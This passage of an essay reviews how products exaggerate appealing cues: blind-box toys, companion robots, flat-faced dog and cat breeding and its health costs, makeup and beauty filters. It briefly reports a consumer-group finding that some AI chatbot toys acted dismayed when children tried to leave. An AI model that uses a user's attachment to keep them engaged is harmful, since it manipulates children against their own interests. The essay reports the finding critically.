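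Designers also make toys that are deliberately half ugly. Labubu, a furry monster by the artist Kasing Lung, has a round face and huge eyes, but also a wide grin full of pointed teeth. Pop Mart, the Chinese company that sells it, reported that the toy line containing Labubu brought in about 4.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, roughly a third of its revenue. The teeth may make the face funnier or easier to recognize among hundreds of sweeter ones. But celebrities carrying the toy and frequent shortages may also have increased demand, so we can't tell from sales how much the design contributed.

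### When a toy draws a parent's feelings

Feeling tender towards a stuffed bear usually does a person no harm. The bear doesn't need feeding, and a child may sleep better with it. It triggers a response that evolved for infants, much as aspartame triggers one that evolved for sugar, but the owner still gets the comfort they wanted. Giving a toy a short snout also harms no animal, whereas a flat face can hurt a dog.

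Companion robots can extend this comfort to people who can't look after a pet. Paro is a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some received Paro, some the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest usual care. The working robot improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people engaged with it more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a soft object shaped like a baby animal.

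Harm is more likely when a firm uses the attachment to sell something else or to keep someone spending. Pop Mart sells many figures in blind boxes, which hide the figure inside until the buyer opens them. Suppose a series has six figures, all equally common, and a collector buys one box at a time. The expected number of boxes needed to get all six is

6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.7

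so more than eight of the boxes will contain duplicates. Collectors can avoid this by trading, or by buying a sealed set where shops offer one. The cute face may be why people want the figures, but the hidden contents make them pay for so many extra ones.

Scott and Nenkov propose curbing indulgence in whimsical products aimed at adults by reminding people of their responsibilities. A firm that profits from the indulgence has little reason to add such a reminder.

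Attachment can also make a product's failure painful. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot would no longer talk to them. Embodied did not plan this, but a child can lose a talking robot because the company behind it shuts down, which cannot happen with an ordinary teddy bear.

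Talking toys can also appeal to a child's concern for them. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US consumer group PIRG tested toys that use AI chatbots and found that some acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave. A child who cares about the toy may stay longer to avoid upsetting it. A parent choosing the toy in a shop would have little chance of noticing this behaviour.

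## What has breeding for infant-like faces done to dogs and cats?

The owner of a flat-faced dog gets the pleasure while the dog suffers much of the harm, whereas someone who eats an over-sweetened biscuit gets both. In the first section, w(x) stands for the good of the buyer, so let v(x) be the good of the animal. Breeders who produce whatever sells best respond to r, and v affects their sales only if buyers notice an animal's poor health and choose a different one because of it.

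The best-documented harm is in *brachycephalic* dogs, which have a shortened skull and a flat face. The best known are pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs. In 2019, 17.6% of dogs in a large set of British veterinary records belonged to brachycephalic breeds, according to *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026). The French bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old.

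### A shorter skull with the same contents

Breeders have shortened the facial bones of flat-faced dogs, but the soft tissue has not shrunk in proportion. *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) describes how, as a puppy grows, the tongue, tonsils and soft palate crowd into a smaller space and obstruct the throat. Inside the nose, the scroll-shaped turbinates keep growing until they press against one another. Many of these dogs also have narrow nostrils from birth. The dog must work harder to inhale, and the extra suction can eventually make its larynx collapse.

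Vets call this condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. Dogs with BOAS snore and tire easily, and some regurgitate their food. They also overheat, because dogs lose heat by moving air through the nose and mouth. Excitement or exercise can bring on severe breathing difficulty, which occasionally kills them.

The short skull causes other problems. The eyes bulge from shallow sockets, so they are easy to scratch, and a fold of skin over the nose may rub against them. Deep folds trap moisture and become inflamed. A short jaw has less room for teeth. A puppy's large head may not fit through its mother's pelvis at birth. In a British survey that Evans and Adams published in 2010, vets had delivered more than 80% of bulldog and French bulldog litters by caesarean, though breeders had planned some of those operations.

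Persian cats have similar faces. Their tear ducts are distorted, so tears often run down the face, and their teeth can be crowded or misaligned. In 2016 Mark Farnworth and colleagues compared photographs of cats with their owners' reports and found that cats with shorter muzzles had more breathing trouble. Owners' reports are weaker evidence than the examinations researchers have done on dogs.

### How short is too short?

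Packer and colleagues measured 700 dogs at a veterinary hospital. They divided the length of each dog's muzzle by the length of its head from between the eyes to the back of the skull. A pug in their photographs had a ratio of 0.08 and a boxer 0.35. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio below 0.1 had brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), a breathing disorder, and no dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more had it.

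They then examined 154 flat-faced dogs, mostly from breeders, and found almost the same relationship between the ratio and the risk of disease. For a dog of no particular breed with a 20 cm neck, the predicted risk at a ratio of 0.1 was 69% in the first study and 68% in the second. At 0.2 it was 31% and 32%. An increase of 0.1 in the ratio therefore cut the odds of disease to about a fifth. In the second study, the vet who judged each dog's breathing before and after a walk could see how flat its face was, which may have influenced some borderline diagnoses.

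Muzzle length is much less useful for choosing between two pugs. Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017), in *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, studied 604 pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs one breed at a time. Narrow nostrils predicted disease in all three breeds, but no breed's final model included the muzzle ratio. One likely reason is that the ratio varies little among pugs, since nearly all of them have very short muzzles. The ratio is also hard to measure on such a small muzzle, and two trained people measuring the same pug differed by 19% on average. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* does report a clear link between shorter muzzles and disease in that breed.

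*A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 898 dogs from 14 other breeds for brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). Muzzle ratio, nostrils and body fat together explained only 20% of the variation in disease. King Charles spaniels had less trouble breathing than their very flat faces would suggest, while only 10.9% of Pekingese breathed normally. Breeders who want healthier puppies would therefore do better to test each dog's breathing than to rely on physical measurements.

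### What veterinary records show

O’Neill, Sahota and colleagues (2022), in *Health of Pug dogs in the UK*, compared a year of records for 4,308 pugs and 21,835 other dogs:

| Disorder | Pugs | Other dogs | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOAS | 6.6% | 0.1% | 53.9 |
| Any upper airway disorder | 16.5% | 3.4% | 6.0 |
| Corneal ulcer (a sore on the eye's surface) | 6.8% | 0.7% | 13.0 |
| Skin fold dermatitis | 2.3% | 0.2% | 11.0 |
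| Gum disease | 7.3% | 12.6% | 0.9 |
| Heart murmur | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.2 |

The last column adjusts for age, sex, neutering, insurance, veterinary group and whether a dog was heavy for its breed. Adjusting for age matters most for gum disease, which mostly affects older dogs. The pugs had a median age of 2.4 years, compared with 4.4 for the other dogs. Pugs had much less gum disease in the raw percentages, but the difference nearly disappears after adjustment.

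The ratio of 53.9 probably exaggerates the difference in breathing trouble, because vets rarely use the label BOAS for long-nosed dogs. The figure for all upper airway disorders is a fairer comparison. But the records also miss many cases. When Liu and colleagues tested dogs directly, 65% of pugs had moderate or severe BOAS, as did 59% of French bulldogs and 51% of bulldogs. Most of those dogs were volunteers, but some had come to the clinic because of their breathing.

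Pugs had higher odds of 23 of the 40 disorders and lower odds of seven. The disadvantage is smaller for flat-faced dogs as a whole, a group that includes many breeds with only slightly shortened faces. McGreevy and colleagues cite a comparison in which these dogs had higher odds of eight of 30 common disorders, lower odds of two, and no significant difference for the other 20.

### Do French bulldogs die at four?

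Estimates of how long these dogs live differ widely. Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022), in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, used records of dogs that had died. McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, used 584,734 dogs, about half of them still alive:

| Breed | Teng and colleagues (mean, deaths only) | McMillan and colleagues (median, living dogs included) |
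|---|---|---|
| French bulldog | 4.5 years | 9.8 years |
| English bulldog | 7.4 years | 9.8 years |
| Pug | 7.7 years | 11.6 years |
| Labrador retriever | 11.8 years | 13.1 years |
| All dogs | 11.2 years | 12.5 years |

French bulldogs became popular so quickly that a study of deaths alone would underestimate their lifespan. Suppose a tenth of the dogs in some breed die at 2 and the rest die at 12, so their average lifespan is 11 years. If breeders produced the first of these dogs five years ago, every death so far has been at age 2, and such a study would put the average lifespan at 2 years. *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs* gives the median age of French bulldogs in an earlier set of English records as 1.2 years.

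The figure of 9.8 years is therefore a better guide than the 4.5 years that campaigners often quote, but it is still nearly three years below the figure for all dogs. McMillan and colleagues put median survival at 11.2 years for flat-faced pedigree breeds and 12.8 for breeds with medium-length skulls. The face may not account for all of that gap, because breeds also differ in size and inherited disease. Tibetan spaniels, which have fairly short muzzles, had a median survival of 15.2 years.

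### The Scottish Fold's ears

Scottish Fold cats have forward-bending ears that make the head look rounder. The fold comes from a variant of the *TRPV4* gene that affects cartilage throughout the body. *An estimation of osteochondrodysplasia prevalence in Australian Scottish Fold cats* describes the resulting disease, osteochondrodysplasia, in which joint spaces narrow and bones in the lower legs grow misshapen. Some cats become lame or have a stiff tail.

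One copy of the variant is enough to fold the ears and can also cause the disease, though its severity varies. Cats with two copies become severely ill. If two cats with one copy each mate, on average a quarter of their kittens will have two copies. Breeders can avoid this by mating a fold-eared cat with a cat that has no copy, but every fold-eared kitten will still carry the variant.

A cat's ears also don't reliably show whether it carries the mutation. Matsumoto, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Straightened Small Pinnae in TRPV4 c.1024G>T Heterozygous Cats*, found seven cats with one copy whose folded ears straightened as they grew up. A breeder who mistook such a cat for a non-carrier could accidentally produce kittens with two copies.

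Genetic testing may have reduced the worst cases. *Genetic Evidence of a Recent Decline and Crossbreed Distribution of TRPV4 c.1024G>T* reports that the share of tested cats with two copies of the variant fell from 14.2% in 2017 to 1.9% in 2024. The share with one copy did not change, which would fit breeders using the test to avoid the sickest kittens while still selling cats with folded ears.

### Do people buy these animals for their faces?

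Owners of flat-faced dogs mostly say looks were their main reason for choosing the breed, according to Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A solution right under our nose?*. Archer and Monton (2011) found that people prefer infant features in pictures of pet dogs and cats. Their finding fits the baby schema experiments in the previous section, but it doesn't show that people want faces as flat as a modern pug's. Youens and colleagues cite their own survey work, in which the British public preferred less extreme faces than these breeds now typically have.

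If so, breeders have gone past the peak of r. Dog shows may be part of the reason, because judges score dogs against a written breed standard and successful show dogs are valuable for breeding. Packer and colleagues quote an American Kennel Club standard under which a bulldog's face should be "extremely short", whereas the British standard was "relatively short".

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, looked at adoptions instead of ratings. They filmed 29 bull-type dogs in British shelters for two minutes each and counted how often each dog raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger. They left out two dogs that had waited unusually long for a home. Among the other 27, dogs that raised their brows more often were adopted sooner. The fitted curve predicts a stay of 50 days for a dog that raised its brows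 five times and 35 days for one that raised them ten times. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer to be adopted.

The researchers warn that none of these correlations would be significant after a standard correction for testing many behaviours. Adopters may also have thought the dogs looked sad. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019) later reported that dogs consistently have a muscle for this movement and wolves do not, and suggested that human preferences had selected for it. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* weakens that argument by reporting the same ability in coyotes, which people never domesticated. Even if Waller and colleagues are right, the movement they studied does not harm the dog, so their result is little evidence about demand for short skulls.

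Fashion explains the timing better than an instinctive liking for infant-like faces does. UK Kennel Club registrations of pugs rose from 2,116 in 2005 to 6,033 in 2020, far too fast for a change in human instincts to be the cause. Ghirlanda, Acerbi and Herzog reported in 2014 that American registrations of a breed often rose for up to ten years after a film featured it. Films have also raised registrations of long-nosed breeds such as collies. Infant-like looks may help a breed catch on, but people also copy one another and follow celebrities, and a fashion can spread without anyone checking whether the dogs are healthy.

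### "Normal for the breed"

Many owners don't recognize the illness in their own dogs. In *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, owners' answers to detailed questions about snoring and breathlessness indicated significant airway obstruction in nearly 40% of dogs, but when asked directly, owners reported breathing problems in only 17.9%. Packer and colleagues explain that owners think the signs are normal because they begin early, last for life and are common in the breed.

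This weakens the usual way a market corrects a bad product. An owner who thinks a pug is supposed to snort has no reason to complain to the breeder, and may recommend the breed to friends. But experience of illness seems to affect owners' views. In the survey *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians*, 84.3% of owners who had had a dog with such problems wanted further measures, compared with 67.7% of other owners of the same breeds.

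### Breathing grades and crossbreeding

In a Royal Kennel Club scheme, an assessor listens to a dog's breathing before and after three minutes of exercise and grades it from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). In 2026 the club began advising breeders not to use dogs with Grade 2 or 3. It had previously allowed Grade 2 dogs with caution.

The new advice would exclude a large part of the breed. Youens and colleagues graded 48 pugs that had not had airway surgery. None was Grade 0, and 24 were Grade 2 or 3. Excluding half the dogs from an already inbred population could make other inherited diseases more common, and a breathing test does not directly address eye or skin problems.

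Crossing pugs with longer-nosed breeds changes the face much faster. Youens and colleagues also examined 99 crosses of pugs with Jack Russell terriers or beagles, and 98 were Grade 0. Owners of the crosses felt about as close to their dogs as pug owners did, and typically paid about £10 a month in vet bills, compared with £42 for pug owners.

The owners were volunteers, and most of the crosses were first-generation, so later generations may vary more. Crossing can also combine weaknesses. Both parent breeds of the beagle crosses are prone to obesity, and more than a third of these crosses were severely overweight. Mixed ancestry doesn't guarantee a long life either. In McMillan's data, median survival was 12.0 years for crossbreeds and 12.7 for pedigree dogs. The benefit here probably comes from the longer muzzle.

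Breeders have a financial reason to resist, since the median price was £1,075 for a pug and £500 to £600 for a cross. Many also value the breed's history and recognizable look. Still, 57.7% of breeders of flat-faced breeds in the *Awareness* survey supported further measures. According to Youens and colleagues, Swedish show judges are less willing and say that breeders must follow the breed standard even when health suffers.

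### Courts and governments

The Netherlands has the strictest rule based on muzzle measurements. In 2019 its government set a ratio of 0.5 as the goal and barred dogs below 0.3 from breeding. The longest-muzzled pug in Packer's hospital study had a ratio of 0.21, so the rule effectively ends pure pug breeding. The average pug cross in Youens's study would pass. The Dutch kennel club stopped issuing ordinary pedigrees to litters whose parents failed, but buyers could still find imported or unregistered puppies. Since January 2026 Dutch law has also banned people from acquiring cats with folded ears.

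In Norway, an animal welfare group sued the national kennel club and several breeders. An Oslo court ruled in 2022 that breeding English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels broke the Animal Welfare Act, and suggested crossing them with other breeds instead. The appeal court cleared the bulldog breeders later that year, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the ruling against breeding Cavaliers, many of which have heart disease or a skull too small for the brain. The kennel club had argued that responsible breeders could improve the breeds from within.

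In November 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to ban breeding dogs and cats for exaggerated features that seriously threaten their health. Regulators will have to decide what counts as exaggerated. A minimum muzzle length is easy to check but would exclude some dogs that breathe well, while a breathing test needs trained assessors.

Britain has no legal minimum muzzle length, but England's licensing rules forbid commercial breeders from breeding a dog if its build or health is likely to harm its puppies. A legal advisory group quoted by Youens and colleagues argues that anyone who worsens the health of a Grade 2 or 3 dog could face prosecution under the Animal Welfare Act, though courts don't have to follow the group's interpretation.

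The Royal Kennel Club has long argued that outright bans would push buyers towards breeders beyond anyone's influence. Many buyers already go to such breeders, since only 18 of the 51 pugs in Youens's study were registered with the club. This supports the club's argument that a ban on registered breeding would achieve little, but it also means that the club's breeding advice doesn't reach most pug breeders.

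## Do cosmetics exaggerate the cues of an attractive face?

Unlike a pug buyer, who gets a face that pleases them, a woman who buys lipstick is often trying to affect how other people respond to her face, though she may also enjoy wearing it. In experiments, makeup raises ratings of women's attractiveness, partly by exaggerating differences between women's and men's faces. But everyday makeup raises ratings only slightly, and many women may wear more than viewers like best.

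### What makeup changes

Eyes and lips are usually darker than the skin around them. Psychologists call the size of this difference *facial contrast*. Russell (2009), in *A sex difference in facial contrast and its exaggeration by cosmetics*, measured it in black-and-white photographs, where each pixel has a lightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Let F be the average lightness of the eyes and lips, and S the average lightness of the skin just around them. Then

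contrast = (S − F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a woman's skin has a lightness of 150, her eyes 112 and her lips 124. F, the average lightness of her eyes and lips, is 118, so her contrast is (150 − 118) ÷ (150 + 118), or 0.12. A dark lipstick reduces the lightness of her lips to 106, which lowers F to 109 and raises her contrast to 41 ÷ 259, or 0.16.

Makeup changes other cues too. Foundation evens out the skin, and blusher adds redness that people associate with good circulation. *Miscalibrations in judgements of attractiveness with cosmetics* (Jones, Kramer and Ward, 2014) describes both as cues to health. Eyeliner, mascara and eye shadow make the eyes look larger, according to *Who's Behind the Makeup?*, and large eyes are more typical of women. Women also tend to have thinner eyebrows, set higher above the eye. Russell points out that beauty guides tell women to pluck their brows from below, which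 exaggerates both differences.

### Telling women from men

Russell photographed 118 students without makeup under the same lights. Among white students, average contrast was 0.123 for women and 0.113 for men. Among East Asian students, it was 0.160 for women and 0.150 for men. The sex difference is small compared with the variation among people. If contrast follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman has higher contrast than a randomly chosen man from the same ethnic group about two-thirds of the time.

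Russell then blended men's and women's faces into one that looked like neither sex. When he lightened the skin and left the eyes and lips alone, the face looked female, and when he darkened the skin, it looked male. Changing only the eyes and lips also altered the face's apparent sex, but lightening or darkening the whole picture had no effect. The result was weaker for real faces. Women with more contrast looked more feminine to 29 raters (a correlation of 0.31), but after he accounted for ethnicity and skin lightness, the correlation fell to 0.24 and was no longer significant.

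Twelve white women did their own makeup as if for a night out. Contrast rose in all 12, from an average of 0.12 to 0.16. In *Sex, beauty, and the relative luminance of facial features*, Russell (2003) had already found that darker eyes and lips made women's faces more attractive and men's faces less so.

Russell argues that this match is very unlikely to be chance, because people could lighten or darken a face in many patterns, and makeup follows the one that distinguishes women's faces from men's. The argument is weakest for the lips, where women did not have significantly more contrast than men, yet makeup raised contrast more than it did at the eyes. People may also darken their eyes and lips just to draw attention to the most expressive parts of the face.

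The viewers had also grown up among women who wear makeup, so they may have learned from cosmetics that high contrast looks feminine. Researchers could check this by testing people who have rarely seen anyone wearing makeup.

### Younger faces and redder lips

Contrast is also a cue to age. *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age* reports that several kinds of contrast fall as people get older, including how dark the eyes and eyebrows are and how red the mouth is compared with the surrounding skin. When the researchers raised the contrast of a face, viewers thought it looked younger.

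*Facial Contrast Is a Cross-Cultural Cue for Perceiving Age* extends this to white, Chinese, Latin American and black South African women's faces. Viewers from each of two cultures judged the higher-contrast versions of the faces younger, although only three of the nine kinds of contrast fell with age in all four groups.

Stephen and McKeegan (2010), in *Lip colour affects perceived sex typicality and attractiveness of human faces*, had viewers adjust the lips in photographs of white people, making them lighter or darker, redder or greener, and bluer or yellower. Viewers made women's lips redder, compared with the skin, to make the faces more attractive and more feminine, and made men's lips less red to make the faces more masculine.

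Increasing the difference in lightness made both sexes more attractive but hardly affected how masculine or feminine they looked. This differs from Russell's results with black-and-white faces and suggests that, in colour, red lipstick makes lips look feminine mainly through its redness.

Stephen and McKeegan suggest that people like red lips because redness shows well-oxygenated blood, which may indicate oestrogen levels, sexual arousal or a healthy heart and lungs. The viewers' choices fit that explanation, but they would also fit a liking for red lips learned from advertisements.

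### How much does makeup change ratings?

Etcoff, Stock and colleagues (2011), in *Cosmetics as a Feature of the Extended Human Phenotype*, tested three amounts of makeup on the same 25 women, who were white, African American or Hispanic. A makeup artist applied it, and the researchers removed all mirrors so that the women's expressions would not change when they saw themselves. One group of 149 adults saw each face for a quarter of a second, and another 119 looked for as long as they wanted. The table shows how much each look raised ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no makeup:

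| Makeup | Attractiveness, quick look | Attractiveness, unlimited time | Trustworthiness, quick look | Trustworthiness, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Heavy | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

When people saw the faces only briefly, they rated those with more makeup as more attractive. With unlimited time, they found the heavy look slightly less attractive than the medium one and less trustworthy than no makeup. The drop in attractiveness from 0.76 to 0.68 is small, and with only 25 faces, it may just mean that the medium look suited these women better.

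The light makeup look barely changed facial contrast but raised attractiveness ratings by almost half a point, so contrast can't fully explain the effect. Smoother or healthier-looking skin may account for much of the rest. At least one of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble's cosmetics business, which had an interest in showing that makeup works.

Most women do their own makeup rather than use a makeup artist. In *Facial cosmetics have little effect on attractiveness judgments compared with identity*, Jones and Kramer (2015) asked 44 young women to do theirs for a night out. Sixty-two people then rated photographs of them. Each rater saw each woman only once, either with or without makeup, so no one could compare the two versions.

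*Facial Cosmetics and Attractiveness* (Jones and Kramer, 2016) used the same method with professional makeup. The study used pictures of 33 women from makeup artists' YouTube videos and photographs of 45 supermodels.

| Faces | Rating without makeup (out of 7) | Rating with makeup | Variation due to makeup | Variation due to differences between women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women, own makeup | 2.88 | 3.13 | 2% | 69% |
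| Women in videos, professional makeup | 3.23 | 4.39 | 33% | 45% |
| Supermodels, professional makeup | 3.67 | 4.53 | 25% | 43% |

Professional makeup raised ratings by 1.16 points for the women in videos and 0.86 for the supermodels, compared with 0.25 for the young women who did their own makeup. But the professional results come from pictures meant to show off an artist's skill or sell fashion. The supermodels' made-up pictures also had different lighting from their bare-faced ones, so makeup may not account for all of their gain.

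In every group, differences between the women mattered more than makeup. Makeup can still be useful, because a woman can change it much more easily than her bone structure. The 2% figure also depends on who took part, and would have been higher for the same gain from makeup if the women had looked more alike.

In both professional groups, women who scored higher without makeup gained less from it. Jones and Kramer suggest that these women already had features that makeup imitates, such as dark eyes and red lips. Some of the pattern may come from the photographs, since an unflattering picture lowers a woman's score without makeup and leaves more room for improvement.

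### More makeup than viewers want

Jones, Kramer and Ward used the same 44 young women to find out how much makeup people like best. They made 21 images of each woman, on a scale where 0% was her bare face and 100% was her own night-out makeup. The images ran from −50%, which exaggerated her bare-faced look, to 150%, which exaggerated the makeup.

Forty-four students moved through each series and stopped where the woman looked most attractive. They did this for their own taste, for what they thought women in general would like, and for what they thought men would like. Male and female students preferred similar amounts of makeup. Both thought that women in general would like more makeup than they did, and that men would like more still. The women in the photographs had put on more makeup than the highest of these estimates.

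CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Study reveals perception of attractiveness is misconstrued* (2014) reports that viewers preferred 40% less makeup than the women wore, while Jones and Kramer later put the preferred amount at close to half. Either figure may understate the amount viewers preferred. The middle of the scale was 50%, and each trial started at a random point, so indifferent or careless viewers would have pulled the average towards 50%. This bias affects all three rounds, so it does not explain why people thought others wanted more makeup than they themselves did.

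An error like this can lead a market to sell heavier makeup than viewers like best. Suppose viewers of both sexes like 60% best, but women believe that men like 80%. Women who want to please men will then buy enough makeup for 80%, and a company that follows its sales will design products for that look. The company has measured demand correctly, but the demand rests on a mistaken belief about what men like.

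The mistake can also sustain itself, because each woman who wears 80% makes it look as though people prefer 80%. Jones and colleagues call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately prefer one thing but wrongly believe others prefer something else. *Misperception of the facial appearance that the opposite-sex desires* describes a similar mistake about the shape of the face.

The experiment doesn't prove that this is why the women wore so much. Nobody asked them whom they wanted to please, or measured what they normally bought. They had also put on makeup for a night out, but viewers judged them in photographs taken with a flash. The most attractive amount of makeup might be higher in a dim bar.

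### Is a made-up face supernormal?

Etcoff and colleagues compare makeup to the red rod that gull chicks pecked more than a real bill, and conclude that cosmetics can create supernormal faces. Whether makeup pushes contrast beyond the natural range depends on which women are used for comparison. Russell's figures imply that contrast among white women without makeup has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so their average with makeup, 0.16, is about two standard deviations above their average without it. Few white women would have that much contrast naturally, but 0.16 is also the average for the East Asian women he photographed without makeup.

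The ratings suggest the same for everyday makeup. The young women who did their own makeup scored lower with it than the women in the videos scored without it. Professional makeup may go further, since the women in the videos scored 4.39 with it, compared with 3.67 for the bare-faced supermodels. However, different students rated the two sets of photographs, which were taken in different ways.

Researchers also disagree about whether liking keeps rising with more makeup. In *Who's Behind the Makeup?*, 35 women did their own makeup, and viewers rated heavy makeup above light. Jones and Kramer found no link between how much makeup a woman seemed to wear and how much her rating rose. The adjustable pictures and Etcoff's unlimited-time results suggest that liking peaks and then falls. These findings could all be true if "heavy" meant different amounts in different experiments. Researchers could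 settle this by applying measured amounts to the same faces and plotting liking against amount, as food developers do with sugar.

*Neuroaesthetics* argues that cosmetic surgery and injections can make a face very attractive by slightly exaggerating features such as the lips, but make it disturbing if they go beyond what seems biologically plausible. It adds that both patients and practitioners feel tempted to go further. The argument is reasonable, but the article doesn't test where the limit lies.

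*Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness* reports that enlarging women's lips in pictures raised their attractiveness ratings, while men's faces were rated higher with smaller lips. Women preferred full lips on other women especially strongly, so a woman who has her lips enlarged may appeal more to other women than to men.

### Men's faces and other cultures

Cosmetics probably don't depend on exaggerating sex differences, even if that helps on women's faces, because they can make men more attractive too. In *Makeup increases attractiveness in male faces*, Batres and Robinson (2022) had a professional apply subtle makeup to 20 men, and 200 people rated the men as more attractive with it than without it. If makeup worked only by making faces more feminine, it should have made the men less attractive. The most likely reason for the result is that makeup can improve the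 look of a man's skin without darkening his eyes and lips much.

Limited evidence suggests that makeup makes faces more attractive across cultures. *Cosmetic enhancement as social signaling*, a comparison of China and the United Kingdom, reports that makeup fairly consistently made faces look more attractive and younger. Its effects on perceived competence, dominance and trustworthiness varied with the viewer's nationality, the ethnicity of the face and the amount of makeup. Many other experiments used a narrow range of faces. In *New research pinpoints why makeup makes female faces look more attractive*, Russell told PsyPost that a later study he worked on included only white women, most of them under 30.

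People in both China and Britain also see international advertising and films, so agreement between them can't show that a preference evolved.

### Fashion, status and pleasure

Women give many reasons for wearing makeup, and some have little to do with attracting men. Jones and Kramer list anxiety about one's face, following social norms, and wanting to seem more sociable or assertive. Other research finds that women care more about what other women think of their looks than about what men think, so a woman may wear makeup to compete with other women or to fit in.

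Makeup can also suggest status. In Etcoff's experiment, all three looks made women seem more competent, and other studies have found that people think women wearing makeup are healthier and earn more. Viewers may partly be responding to the care, time or money that makeup suggests. A woman whose employer expects makeup could also have a good reason to wear it even if it didn't make her more attractive.

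Fashion explains details of makeup that evolved cues do not. Blue eye shadow does not resemble the coloring of a healthy face, and thick eyebrows came back into style in the 2010s even though thinner ones are more typical of women. In ancient Egypt, men as well as women lined their eyes with dark kohl. These examples are evidence against the idea that all makeup exaggerates femininity. But fashion may still vary within limits set by what people find attractive, since few fashions have made women's lips blend into their skin and their eyes look smaller.

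Some people wear makeup because they enjoy colour, the skill involved or looking unlike everyone else. A viewer's rating of attractiveness can't measure that benefit. If a woman loves her purple lipstick, it may be a good purchase for her even if it lowers her rating.

### Beauty filters

A beauty filter changes a photograph or video instead of the face. It can smooth skin and redden lips as makeup does, but also enlarge the eyes or narrow the nose. *What is beautiful is still good* (2024) applied the same AI-based filter to a large and varied set of faces. Perceived attractiveness rose for 96.1% of the people and stayed the same for the rest, regardless of gender, age or race. The filtered faces also benefited from a *halo effect*, in which people assume that someone attractive has other good qualities.

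That gain is more consistent than in any of the makeup experiments, and it takes one tap instead of an hour with a makeup artist. A filter developer can also search much faster than a lipstick company, which has to make a new shade and wait for sales. The developer could show slightly different filters to thousands of users in a day and keep the ones they post most often. The developer could use these posts to tune the filter to what users like about their own faces, or use the comments to tune it to what other people like.

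The experiment measured how strangers rate filtered pictures, not how people feel about themselves after using a filter. Someone may feel more confident posting a picture, or may start to dislike their face in the mirror. In November 2024 TikTok announced that it would stop under-18s from using some filters that change facial features, because of concern that filters could have this negative effect. A filter also doesn't change how someone looks in person, and the difference may disappoint both people when they meet.

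### When everyone looks better

Etcoff and colleagues quote a market forecast that put world sales of colour cosmetics at $41.4 billion by 2015. Makeup can raise a woman's confidence while she wears it and also lower the confidence of the women who see her. Women rate themselves as more attractive with makeup on and report more confidence after a professional makeover, but Jones and colleagues cite research in which pictures of idealized women made other women less satisfied with their own looks.

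Part of makeup's benefit is an advantage over other people, which disappears when everyone wears it. Suppose two women apply for the same job, and the interviewer initially rates Maria 5.0 out of 7 and Kate 4.8. Makeup would add 0.3 to either score. If only Kate wears it, she leads by 5.1 to 5.0. If both wear it, Maria leads by 5.3 to 5.1, the same gap as when neither did, and both have spent time and money. Either woman would lose ground if she alone stopped. Etcoff and colleagues suggest that photography and makeup may have fed this kind of arms race, since cosmetics use rose steeply once photography arrived.

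The gains from makeup are not purely relative, since wearers may enjoy it and other people may enjoy looking at them. If less attractive women gain more from makeup, as Jones and Kramer's results suggest, it also narrows differences in attractiveness instead of raising everyone equally.

The rating experiments can't show how much of the gain would survive if everyone wore makeup, because Jones and Kramer's viewers saw made-up and bare faces mixed together. Researchers could test this by varying the proportion of made-up faces. If a bare face scored lower when most of the faces around it were made up, then each woman's makeup would make the others look slightly less attractive. A woman who wanted to wear less would then be at a disadvantage if the others didn't, much like a soup company that cuts its salt when its competitors don't.

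## Do competitive markets inevitably exploit consumers' reward weaknesses?

A company that makes its soup less salty may lose customers to rivals with saltier soup, even if those customers would have been better off staying. Some economists conclude that competition pushes firms to exploit whatever weaknesses buyers have. Critics reply that buyers learn from experience, and that people often buy tempting things because they want them.

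### A trick for every weakness

The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competitive markets inevitably exploit consumers' weaknesses. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own.

Akerlof and Shiller's argument starts with supermarket queues, in a passage that Strether (2015) quotes in *Angling for Dollars*. Shoppers join the shortest queue, so the queues end up about equally long. Business people likewise enter whichever trade offers unusual profits, until those profits are gone. If exploiting a human weakness offers unusual profits, someone will do that too. Kiplinger's *A Sucker Born Every Minute?* quotes their conclusion that the free market "generates a supply of phishes for any human weakness."

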